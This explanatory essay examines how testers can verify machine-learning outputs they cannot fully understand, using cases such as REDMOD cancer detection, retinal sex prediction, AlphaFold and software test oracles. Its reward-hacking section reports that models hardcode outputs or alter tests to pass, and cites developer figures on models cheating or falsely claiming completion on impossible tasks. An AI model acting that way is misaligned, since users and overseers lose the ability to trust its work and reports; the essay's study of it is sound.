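# Whether testers can verify outputs of systems they do not fully understand

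## The kinds of understanding a tester may lack

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. They read medical scans, translate letters, write software and prove theorems, and in most of these uses somebody has to decide whether the result is right. That person often cannot follow the steps inside the system, and sometimes could not have done the task herself. Software engineers, philosophers of science and doctors have studied this problem in largely separate literatures, and they do not all mean the same thing by "understand".

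A case from medicine helps distinguish these kinds of understanding. Pancreatic cancer is usually found late because in its early stages it causes few symptoms and the pancreas looks normal on a scan. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, published in the journal *Gut* in 2026, describes REDMOD, a model that researchers at the Mayo Clinic built to find the disease sooner. They tested it on 493 abdominal CT scans, 63 of them from people later diagnosed with the disease. REDMOD flagged 73.0% of those 63, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists caught 38.9%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68.0% and radiologists caught 23.0%.

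Suppose a radiologist reads a scan as normal, but REDMOD flags it. She looks at the pancreas again and still sees nothing abnormal. What would she need to know to check the flag?

She might want a better account of what early pancreatic cancer looks like. That would be *task understanding*, which means knowing how to do the task, as distinct from being able to recognise when somebody has done it well. Radiologists have plenty of it for visible tumours, though part of it is tacit, a skill they can use but can't put into words. They have much less of it for tumours at this early stage.

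She does know that the flag was right if the patient goes on to develop pancreatic cancer. The *success criterion* is whatever determines whether an output counts as correct, such as a rule, a label, a measurement, a formal statement or a judge. Software testers call any means of deciding this a *test oracle*. The study used the same criterion as she does. BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*, describes a comparison between 219 patients whose scans had passed a radiologist's review before their diagnosis and 1,243 who had not developed the disease up to three years later. This criterion is about as clear as any in medicine, but she will learn the result a year or so too late for it to help with the scan on her screen.

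A tester may also lack an understanding of how the system works, though REDMOD is more open than most. The software outlines the pancreas, computes 40 measurements, mostly of its texture, and passes them to several classifiers, whose results it combines. About 90% of these measurements come from wavelet filters, which split an image into coarser and finer patterns. A radiologist could learn all of this in an afternoon, but it would hardly help them tell whether a particular pancreas contains a cancer.

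Mayo Clinic's announcement describes the model as flagging "elevated risk", which is much weaker than a diagnosis. The flag also depends on a cutoff that people choose, so a radiologist who does not know the cutoff does not fully know what the flag means. The researchers chose the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is a test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) plus its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) minus one. This gives the two rates equal weight, although missing a cancer and alarming a healthy person are hardly equal harms. A hospital can move the cutoff without retraining the model, so the same scan could be flagged at one hospital and not at another.

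Her position would be easier if she had something she could see. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) followed radiologists at a large American hospital who formed their own opinion of a scan before opening an AI tool's results. The lung tool circled each suspected nodule, a small lump that may or may not be cancer, and gave no reasons. Its results differed from the radiologist's in most of the cases the researchers watched. One doctor wanted to know how it could tell "that this is a nodule, but this isn't", and she had no way to find out. The chest radiologists could still check the circles by zooming in, changing the contrast and pulling up older scans. One of them recognised two unexpected marks as normal bits of bone, and another accepted two of three marks and rejected the third. They knew the task well enough to judge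 the tool's results without knowing how it produced them. Radiologists mostly can't check REDMOD's flag this way.

### Sudoku, chess and Finnish

These kinds of understanding are easier to tell apart in everyday examples, such as checking a solved sudoku. Each row, column and box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once, and the puzzle's original digits must be unchanged. A child can check this even if she could not have solved the puzzle and knows nothing about the program that did. Her ignorance does no harm because she can apply the success criterion directly to the grid.

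Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the term "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a user decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or the argument for it, without access to the model's internals. In their example, a language model outputs the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks it by comparing speaker and room requirements with fixed records. They also warn against the shortcut of asking the model to explain itself, because the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

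A chess engine's move is harder to verify. The tester knows the rules, what "rook to e1" means, and what counts as winning. That is not enough to judge a single move in the middle of a game, since checkmate may be forty moves away and depends on everything in between. Reading the engine's code would not help much either. The code for Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is public, but a weak player who read all of it would still not see why the rook belongs on e1.

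Suppose a translator who works between English and French is given a letter in Finnish, which she cannot read, and is told that it is a translation of an English original. She knows how people translate and what makes a translation good, but she cannot apply that knowledge because she does not know what the letter says. Studying the translation software would not tell her. A friend who reads English and Finnish could tell her in five minutes, even if he had never thought about how translation works.

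### One output or the whole system

Checking a flag, a grid or a letter is *output verification*, which means establishing that a particular output is correct. *System verification* means establishing that a system will give correct or acceptable outputs on inputs not yet seen. The two are easy to confuse, and REDMOD illustrates why they should be kept separate.

A surgeon who finds a tumour in a patient whose scan REDMOD flagged knows that this flag was right, but not how often the others are. A doctor can also know how accurate the system is without knowing whether a particular flag is right. Among 539 people without the disease from several hospitals, REDMOD correctly cleared 81.3%. Suppose large trials confirm this figure and the 73% detection rate, and doctors then run the system on 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a hidden cancer (an invented proportion). It would flag about 7 of the 10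 people with cancer and about 185 of the 990 without it. Fewer than 4% of the flagged people would have cancer, so a doctor who knew the system's accuracy thoroughly should still expect a flagged patient not to have a tumour.

The tester has to know what the flag means before she can check it. If it means "this patient has cancer", she should probably call it wrong, but if it means "elevated risk", it is right, since the patient's risk has gone from 1% to nearly 4%.

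The gap between system and output also exists outside medicine. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) traces it to how people choose models. The best model is by definition the one with the lowest expected error over random cases, so any guarantee it carries applies to the average, not to a particular case. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) start from the same problem in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, and it is an old one in computer science. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) credits Blum and Kannan with the idea, in the mid-1980s, of gaining confidence in software one input at a time, without verifying the full program.

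The one exception is a mathematical proof that a program is correct on every input, which shows that each output is correct if the computer runs the program as written.

### Building a system without knowing its method

People can build a working system without knowing how it works because training does not require anyone to write down how to do the task. A model is in effect a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. To train a neural network, the most common kind of model today, engineers collect examples for which they already have the answers, such as scans together with a record of who later fell ill. They start with arbitrary parameters, run examples through the formula and compute the *loss*, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the answers. The computer then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower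 the loss. It makes all those changes at once and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter and η for the size of the step. The engineers stop when the outputs score well enough, preferably on examples they held back from training.

REDMOD's makers used some knowledge of their own in deciding to measure texture, but the link between particular textures and cancer came from 156 scans of people who were later diagnosed and 813 of people who were not.

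A person can understand a very small network by reading its weights. A perceptron, a design from 1958, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Nobody can work out the method of a network with billions of weights in this way, even though every weight is recorded.

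### Opacity, and three ways to reduce it

Philosophers of science first met this problem in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the elements that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Which elements are relevant can vary from person to person, as when one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include.

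On this definition, opacity depends on the person as well as the process, so REDMOD can be opaque to the radiologist and less so to its makers. The definition is also very strict, because a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know even one of its relevant elements. Most modern machinery is therefore opaque to most of the people who use it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This view is more useful to a tester, who usually knows some of the elements and wants to find out whether they are the ones that matter. *Opacity* can then mean the general condition in which people cannot know or follow the steps that lead a system from input to output.

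Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what exactly people are missing when a system is opaque, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Large climate models can lack it even though people wrote every line, because over the years programmers add patches that make the model run and that no theory motivates.
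- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists had two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, that were supposed to compute the same thing. Coding errors went unnoticed until a team compared the results.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and no amount of reading the algorithm or the code would reveal it.

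A tester can have one kind of understanding without the others. Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel disagrees and argues that one could trace how every neuron in a network responds to an image and still not know why the network classified the image correctly. We know how the learning algorithm works, but not how the learned algorithm gets its result.

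Sources disagree about whether a tester needs such understanding. In earlier work, which Creel quotes, Humphreys was prepared to "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" where opacity cannot be removed, and to improve models by trial and error. Creel objects that scientists often can't verify a result except by computation, so seeing the process is one of the few ways they can catch errors. *Critical Engagement* (2025) goes further for medicine, arguing that designers should build models so that practitioners can understand how a recommendation came about and engage with it critically. Such understanding isn't always necessary, since nobody needs to see inside the solver to check the sudoku. Creel's objection is much stronger for the pancreatic scan, where the true answer comes too late to be useful and a tester can't check the result by eye.

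A *black-box test* uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A *white-box test* also uses its internals, such as its code, its weights or its activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce an output). The REDMOD study included elements of both. The researchers ran the model on scans of the same patients from different dates and got the same answer 90–92% of the time. This test didn't use the model's internals. The result is reassuring, though a model can be consistently wrong. The researchers also examined which measurements the predictions relied on. The chance that the model would rank a random pre-cancer scan above a random healthy one was 0.82 with wavelet-filtered textures and 0.74 with unfiltered features, so the filtered textures carry much of the signal. Explaining why those textures precede a tumour requires knowledge of the pancreas that the weights alone cannot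 provide.

This raises two questions, whether people must understand a task before they can automate it and what a checker must understand to tell a right output from a wrong one. The questions are separate because a team might well automate a task that nobody understands and then find that nobody can check the results.

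## Whether a task must be understood before it can be automated

For most of the history of computing, there was a good argument that nobody could automate a task without understanding it:

1. To automate a task is to give a machine rules for doing it.
2. People can give a machine only the rules they can state.
3. People who can state the rules for a task understand the task.

If all three premises are true, somebody understood every task that people have automated well enough to do it and write down how. That person need not be the program's user or the programmer. A clerk can run a payroll program without knowing tax law, and the programmer may have got the rules from an accountant.

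### From Lovelace to Autor

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave an early version of the claim that a task must be understood before it can be automated. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", she wrote, and she denied that it could originate anything. Her main example was the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many mathematical formulas. She broke the calculation into single steps of arithmetic, each on its own punched card. The first number takes nine cards and the second takes fourteen. Twenty-five are enough for all the rest, because the engine repeats the same group of eleven for each further number.

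Lovelace thought that people had to understand the method of a calculation before a machine could do it, but did not have to know the answers in advance. She suggested using such an engine on the moon's orbit, for which astronomers had published competing calculations of about 295 coefficients. The calculations agreed exactly on only 101 coefficients and differed on the sign of fourteen. The astronomers knew how to do the calculation, and she thought that most such discrepancies were errors in carrying it out.

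In *Computer Programming as an Art* (1974), the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed that science is whatever people understand well enough to teach to a computer, and that dealing with anything else is an art. By this definition, writing a program tests how deeply somebody understands a subject.

Knuth, in *Don Knuth's Foreword to A=B*, dated 1995, gives an example of an art that had become a science. Evaluating sums of binomial coefficients (the numbers in Pascal's triangle) used to take a flash of insight, until mathematicians found a mechanical procedure. Knuth had a sum whose first values were 1, 8, 88 and 1,088, and he could see no pattern in them. Within minutes the procedure gave him a formula for each value from the two before it:

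n³Sₙ = 16(n − ½)(2n² − 2n + 1)Sₙ₋₁ − 256(n − 1)³Sₙ₋₂

For n = 2, the right-hand side is 16 × 1.5 × 5 × 8 − 256 = 704, and dividing by 8 gives 88, as it should. Knuth had not foreseen the formula, but the procedure's designers understood why it works.

Plenty of human skill does not fit this definition. People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same, and children learn to ride bicycles without any physics. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, writing in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is consistent with the argument from rules. If anything, it makes automation look harder, because somebody must both understand the task and be able to put that understanding into words.

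In 2014 the economist David Autor used Polanyi's observation to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work follow procedures that a programmer can write out, but nobody could write out how to persuade a client or clean a cluttered room. The work programmers could specify was mostly in middle-paid jobs, while the rest was in well-paid professions and badly paid services. Computers therefore reduced employment in middle-paid jobs, while employment grew in the higher-paid and lower-paid ones.

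This is good evidence that the argument described programming as people practised it for decades, but much weaker evidence that automation has to work that way. Autor later wrote that machine learning had removed the limit. One of his examples is recognising a chair. A rule that requires legs and a back excludes stools, and a looser rule includes tables. A model trained on enough labelled pictures can tell chairs from tables even though nobody has written a satisfactory rule.

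### A teacher who does not know the method

Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people, each writing as fast as he did, would need about fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it. If the teacher used signals for reward and punishment, the machine would become more likely to repeat whatever had shortly preceded a reward and less likely to repeat whatever had preceded a punishment. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict some of the machine's behaviour.

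Turing explained how a machine can change its own rules even though its rules are supposed to fix everything it does. The rules for learning stay the same, while learning changes other, more temporary rules. In a modern neural network, engineers write the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. The first premise is therefore true of the training procedure, since engineers have to understand how to adjust weights to reduce errors, but it is false of the task, because knowing how to adjust weights doesn't involve knowing anything about chairs.

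Turing also distinguished "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, from "laws of behaviour", such as the fact that a man squeaks if you pinch him. People can consciously follow a rule of conduct, while a law of behaviour holds whether or not anyone knows it. Nobody has a complete set of rules of conduct for recognising faces, but laws of behaviour may still govern how people do it, and a machine might come to behave according to similar laws without anyone writing them down.

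The third premise has problems too. Turing said machines often surprised him because he had not worked out what his instructions implied. He thought it a fallacy to assume that a person who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. For the same reason, perhaps nobody fully understands a large climate model, even though people wrote all of it.

Turing's teacher still has to know when to give a reward, because rewards given at random would teach the machine nothing. Even well-chosen rewards carry little information if the teacher has no other way to communicate, since each reward or punishment conveys little more than the answer to one yes-or-no question.

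The teacher's knowledge often comes from people who can do the task. In *Q&A*, a post on his website, Justin Skycak describes the usual way to build an image classifier: collect pictures, have people label them, and train a model to predict the label a person would choose. The labellers must be able to do the task, but they can pass on their knowledge by example even if they can't put it into words, which gets around Polanyi's problem.

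It also leaves open a weaker version of the old argument, that somebody has to be able to do the task even if nobody has to state the rules. The next case shows that this version is false too.

### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the optic disc where the nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, the small central area for the sharpest vision. An eye doctor can find signs of diabetes and other diseases in the photograph, but she cannot readily tell whether the eye belongs to a man or a woman.

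Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks at Google to identify a patient's sex from photographs of the retina. They used photographs from 284,335 patients and records of each patient's sex. Training adjusted each network's 22 million parameters until its outputs came close to the records. The researchers then tested the system on two groups of new patients, of 12,026 and 999. Given a random man and a random woman from either group, the system would correctly tell which was which about 97% of the time.

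Nobody needed to know how men's and women's retinas differ to train a system to tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. The labels came from records, because a person's sex is easy to find out by other means. Asking eye doctors to label the photographs by examining them would have been useless.

Good labels alone were not enough for accurate predictions. In the same study, researchers trained a network to predict body mass index, but its predictions accounted for only 13% of the variation among patients. For a blood test that measures average sugar levels, the figure was 9%. The researchers had measurements to train on in both cases, so either the photographs contain little information about these quantities or the training failed to find it.

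Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps of the regions of the eye that mattered most for each prediction. For sex, these mostly highlighted the optic disc. However, they made the maps with smaller and less accurate networks than the ones that produced the main results, so the maps are only indirect evidence of how the better networks worked.

Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then came close to it without writing any code, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They were mostly clinicians who uploaded photographs and labels to a Google service that automatically chose the network's design, so they knew even less about their model than Google's engineers had known about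 theirs. The model correctly classified 86.5% of new photographs and 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess.

The model did worse on photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where many patients have serious eye disease. Its accuracy there was 78.6% overall, 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for eyes with a diseased one. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained their own model on a mixed group of patients, and it would rank a man and a woman correctly about 80% of the time. The signal is real, but the first figure of 97% was not a good guide to how well such models would do in every clinic.

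People have since learned part of what the networks were using, or at least found differences that a person can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that women's photographs have stronger greens and blues, a more oval optic disc, and one of the main arteries closer to the fovea. A simple statistical formula using features like these reached about 78% on the same ranking measure in young adults, though the small sample makes this figure hard to compare with the others. Still, the task was automated first and some understanding of it came afterwards, which is the reverse of the order the old argument requires.

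### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can find the shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein or by imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope, but this can take months or years for one protein. Biologists therefore wanted to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence, which is much easier to obtain.

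Researchers had known for decades that the amino acid sequence alone determines the shape of many proteins, and they knew roughly which forces act between the atoms. But this did not give them a practical way to predict a protein's shape. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many to try one by one.

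They did have an excellent way to score a prediction. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has collected structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Every two years, teams receive the sequences, submit predicted shapes, and wait while the organisers compare them with the laboratory results. The main score, called GDT, comes from laying the predicted shape over the real one and measuring how far each amino acid is from where it should be:

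GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right place, P₂ is the percentage within two, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is 83.75. Anyone with the two sets of coordinates can compute the score without a theory of how proteins fold.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. For many proteins, its errors were about as small as the uncertainty in the laboratory structures. DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories deposited in a public database over several decades.

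AlphaFold 2's designers started with some knowledge of their task, whereas the retinal researchers had started with almost none. Biologists had noticed that when two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other across related species. AlphaFold 2 takes related sequences as input, so it can use this pattern. The designers also built some knowledge of geometry into the network. Understanding the task helped them a great deal, even though they could not have written down a method for turning any sequence into a shape.

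By 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had released AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and AlphaFold 3, released the same year, extended the predictions to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but still does not explain how the chain folds into it. Most of the proteins have no laboratory structure, so a biologist who uses one of the predictions is relying on AlphaFold's accuracy on other proteins and on the confidence scores that come with its output.

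### What has to exist instead

In both cases people automated a task without knowing a method for it, but they could not have done so without a success criterion. The retinal researchers could score outputs against the patients' records, and DeepMind could score them against structures determined in the laboratory. Without such scores, a training procedure cannot determine which changes to the weights improve the outputs.

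The criterion only has to cover enough examples for training and testing. If it were available for every new case, there might be little need for the system.

Language models can learn a task without anyone scoring their work on it. Engineers trained early ones only to predict the next word in a text, and some could then translate. There was a criterion, but it was for a different task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses relying on this effect, called *generalisation*, deliberately. Developers would train a system on tasks that people can score and hope that its ability carries over to tasks they can't. They would have to predict whether it had, because they could not directly measure performance on the second kind of task. A company could build a translator this way by accident, but it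 would need somebody who could tell a good translation from a bad one to find out that it had.

Contrary to the old argument, then, people can automate a task without understanding how to do it. But they can't deliberately automate a task, or know that they have succeeded, unless something distinguishes better outputs from worse ones.

### Whether choosing the criterion is itself understanding

A defender of the old argument might say that this concedes the point, because someone has to choose the criterion, and that surely requires understanding the task.

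Automating a task takes some knowledge of it. Korot and colleagues scored their model against each person's recorded sex, which came from a central registry and which some participants had later updated. One photograph in their test set came from a person whose genetic sex differed from the record. The model predicted the genetic sex, so its output counted as a mistake. Whether it was one depends on whether the researchers wanted the model to predict recorded or genetic sex, and training could not settle that for them.

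A high GDT score means that a predicted protein structure agrees with the one found in the laboratory. A crystal holds a protein in a fixed arrangement, while in a living cell the protein may move between several shapes, and some stretches may have no stable shape at all. A biologist therefore has to decide whether the laboratory structure shows the shape she cares about.

But this is knowledge of what counts as a right answer, not of how to reach one. An eye doctor knows what it means for a patient to be a man, but that does not help her tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Lovelace and Knuth were talking about knowledge of methods. If "understanding a task" includes any knowledge of what the task is, the claim that people must understand a task before they automate it is true but almost trivial.

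Skycak's objection is more practical. He accepts that someone could in theory apply a learning algorithm to a problem without knowing how to solve it by hand, but says that in practice the first attempt usually fails and has to be debugged. Debugging it means spotting differences between what the model is doing and what it should be doing, so people must understand the problem well enough to check the results by hand.

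This is good advice for many projects, but Korot and colleagues could not follow it, because looking at a retina would not have told them whether an output was right. They looked for problems in other ways. They trained the model a second time and got nearly the same performance. Their training data came from UK Biobank, and they kept all of each participant's photographs in either the training set or the test set, not both. Otherwise the model might have scored well by recognising features it had learned from a person's other eye.

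They also tested the model on Moorfields photographs taken with a different camera. If a clinic had photographed most of its men with one camera and most of its women with another, a model could score well by learning to recognise the camera. At Moorfields, accuracy on eyes with a healthy fovea was within about one percentage point of the original result, so this kind of shortcut probably does not explain much of the model's success.

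These checks required people who knew about eyes, cameras and medical records and could think of ways for a model to score well for the wrong reason, but none required the ability to tell a person's sex from a retina. Skycak is right that debugging takes understanding, but that understanding need not include how to do the task.

### Reward hacking

Even a carefully chosen criterion can go wrong, because training favours whatever scores well. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system meets the criterion but misses its purpose. This could already happen in Turing's scheme, where a reward makes the machine more likely to repeat whatever it did beforehand, even if the teacher wanted something else.

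Suppose a company trains a model to write code and scores each program by whether it passes a set of tests. In one exercise, the model must write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the test checks that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. The model could write a program that sorts, write a single line that outputs 1, 2, 3 whenever the input is 3, 1, 2, or alter the test so that everything passes. If the company records only whether the test passed, all three earn the same reward. The shortcuts may even be easier to find during training, especially when the real task is difficult.

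One way to measure this is to give a model coding tasks that have no honest solution. A model working properly should report that it failed. Bowkis and colleagues quote the developers' own published figures. On impossible tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed the task in 29% of samples. Both companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

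These figures do not show which of the two models was more honest, because one counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports. They also do not mean that either model cheated on nearly half or a third of its ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But Bowkis and colleagues say that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, with impossible tasks as the extreme case. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to use models on the problems that people find hardest. False reports are a particular problem for a user who can't read code, since she may have no way to judge whether the task is done except the model's statement that it has finished.

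A programmer who looked at the one-line sorting program would see the trick immediately. Someone who can't program could still catch it by running a second, held-back test on the list 9, 4, 5. She would need to know what a sorted list looks like, but not how to write a program that sorts one. She would also need to suspect that passing the first test might not be enough.

Holding back a second test is much harder when the criterion is a person's opinion, as it often is for an essay or a research plan. If reviewers consistently miss some kind of mistake, they will approve outputs containing it as readily as correct ones, and training on their approval will not remove it.

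## Judging outputs when no correct answer is known in advance

The held-back test catches the one-line sorting program because the tester knows that 9, 4, 5 should become 4, 5, 9. When a program computes something new, nobody knows the right output in advance. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker discussed such cases in her 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. Most accounts of testing assumed that testers could compare a program's output with the expected one. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no test oracle exists for it, or if finding the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

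*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, quotes Elaine Weyuker's description of programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". She also described programs with too much output to check in full, and cases where the tester is confident in a wrong answer. Testers call the difficulty of judging whether outputs are correct in such cases the *oracle problem*, and the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) named it the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

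A tester who doesn't know the correct answer can still reject some wrong ones. Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, gives an example in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 × 2.74312 is, but anyone can reject 7,000,000. He also argues that every oracle, or means of judging a test result, is incomplete, because a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 is broken even if it outputs 4. An oracle can therefore lead a tester to accept a faulty result (a *miss*) or reject a good one (a *false alarm*).

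### Manino's paradox

Exhaustive testing would need an oracle that gives the right output for any possible input. In *A Tale of Two Oracles*, Manino points out that this is paradoxical, since anyone who had such an oracle could use it instead of the system they were testing.

An oracle that is fast, cheap and available for every input could replace the system being tested, but few oracles meet all three conditions. A laboratory can determine a protein's shape, but it may take months, so biologists have good reason to use AlphaFold and check only some of its predictions. For REDMOD, the oracle is the patient's later diagnosis, which comes too late to replace the scan.

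Manino's talk includes a case where the oracle is complete but takes a lot of computation to run. Engineers often compress a neural network by storing its weights with fewer bits, and they want the compressed network to behave like the original. The original gives the right answer for every input, but running it uses the computation that compression is meant to save. Comparing the two networks is still useful because compression can change a network's behaviour even when its accuracy stays the same. In one small network for classifying irises, a safety property held with 6-bit numbers, failed with 7-bit numbers and held again with 8-bit numbers.

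The paradox also depends on the oracle being able to produce answers. The rules of sudoku are a complete oracle for a finished grid, but a tester can use them only to check whether a grid is right, so she would still want a program to find a correct one.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Barr and colleagues sort test oracles into four kinds: specified, derived, implicit and human. *The "Oracle Problem" and Its Impacts in Mixed Reality* (Lehman, 2023) lists them in this order, following engineers' preference.

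A *specified oracle* checks outputs against a formal statement of what the software should do. For example, a program might keep a stack of items that users can add to or remove from only at the top. Its specification might require that adding an item and then removing one leaves the stack unchanged, unless the stack was already full. A computer can check this thousands of times. The method depends on somebody having written a specification that describes what people want.

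Lehman, a software engineer at NASA, argues that specified oracles are unsuitable for machine learning, because people who could formally specify the solution would not need machine learning. This is right about recognising cats or early tumours, but too sweeping. Specifying what counts as a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, and people may reasonably use machine learning to find one.

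A *derived oracle* comes from something that already exists, such as a manual or an earlier version of the program. After an update, testers often run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate any differences in features that should not have changed. They assume the old version was right. Testers can also record many runs of a program and infer rules that always held, such as a balance never falling below zero. A person must then decide which rules are real requirements and which are accidents of the recorded runs. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Daikon, a tool that infers such rules, in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

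*Implicit oracles* detect faults that almost any program should avoid, such as crashing or freezing. They require little knowledge of the task, so testers can feed a program millions of random inputs and wait for it to crash. They are much less useful for language models, which can output a false sentence without crashing or freezing.

When no other check is available, a person acts as a *human oracle* and judges the output. People are slow and make mistakes, although better test cases and AI critics can help them. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged outputs faster and more accurately when the test inputs resembled real words instead of random characters. Aleti (2023), in *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems*, points out that reviewers may also disagree about what makes a story or picture good.

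When testers don't know the correct answer, they can use two kinds of derived oracle that compare outputs with each other. Metamorphic testing compares several outputs of one program, and pseudo-oracles compare the outputs of different programs.

### Metamorphic testing

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how a program's outputs for different inputs should relate to each other. Suppose a tester wants to check a program that computes the sine of an angle, but she has no table of sines. She knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so she can enter 0.5 and π − 0.5 (about 2.6416) and see whether the outputs match. If a bug makes the program return x itself, the outputs will be 0.5 and 2.6416, so at least one must be wrong. She can find this out without knowing that the right answer is about 0.479.

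But a program that always returns 0 passes this test for every x. She could add a second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, which catches it. She may also remember that sin(0) = 0 and sin(π/2) = 1. Here is how four wrong programs do on these checks:

| What the program returns | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | Squares add up to 1 | sin(0) = 0 | sin(π/2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
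| 0.7071… (1/√2) | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| −sin(x) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| sin(x + 0.1 sin(4x)) | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The last program is wrong for most angles. For x = 0.5 it returns about 0.557, but it passes all four checks because its errors have the same symmetry as the sine function. Testing it against the rule for the sine of a sum of two angles would reveal the error, but a tester who knew that rule would know nearly enough about sines to calculate them herself, which is Manino's paradox.

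Metamorphic relations need not involve arithmetic. A search for pages that contain either of two words should return at least as many results as a search for one of them. Manino and his colleagues tested how RoBERTa, an older language model, classified text as positive or negative. Adding "Thank you." before two film reviews should not change which one the model scores as more positive. They formed more than 112 million such comparisons from about 11,000 reviews without labelling any of them, and RoBERTa broke the relation in 5% to 10% of cases, depending on the added text.

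The relation has to be true, or the test will produce false alarms. In Aleti's example, an image classifier should give the same answer when someone brightens or darkens a photograph of a cat. That is reasonable for small changes, but if the photograph becomes completely black, "no cat" is a good answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ran a test of this kind on 15 more recent language models with publicly available weights. They gave each model pairs of claims, exactly one of which was true, and had it judge each claim separately. One pair consisted of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If a model accepted both, it must have been wrong about one of them, and a tester could tell this without knowing any arithmetic.

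Two models that check each other can make the same mistake. In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals an error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and a tester without an answer key can't distinguish them from correct ones.

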